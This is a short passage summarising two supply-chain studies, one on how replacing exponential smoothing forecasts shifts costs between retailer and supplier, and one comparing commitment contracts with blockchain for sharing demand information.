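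A change can also lower a retailer and supplier's combined cost while raising the supplier's own. *Impact of Exponential Smoothing on Inventory Costs in Supply Chains* reports cases of this in which the retailer replaces exponential smoothing with the best available forecast. The change would pass an evaluation based on combined cost, though the supplier might reasonably ask for a share of the saving.

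*Truth, trust, and trade-offs* (2025) compares a commitment contract with blockchain, a shared record that gives the supplier reliable information. Both can remove the supplier's uncertainty about what the retailer knows, but the contract can also reduce the supplier's risk from demand. In many cases, blockchain leaves the supplier and the supply chain as a whole worse off, although the retailer prefers it.
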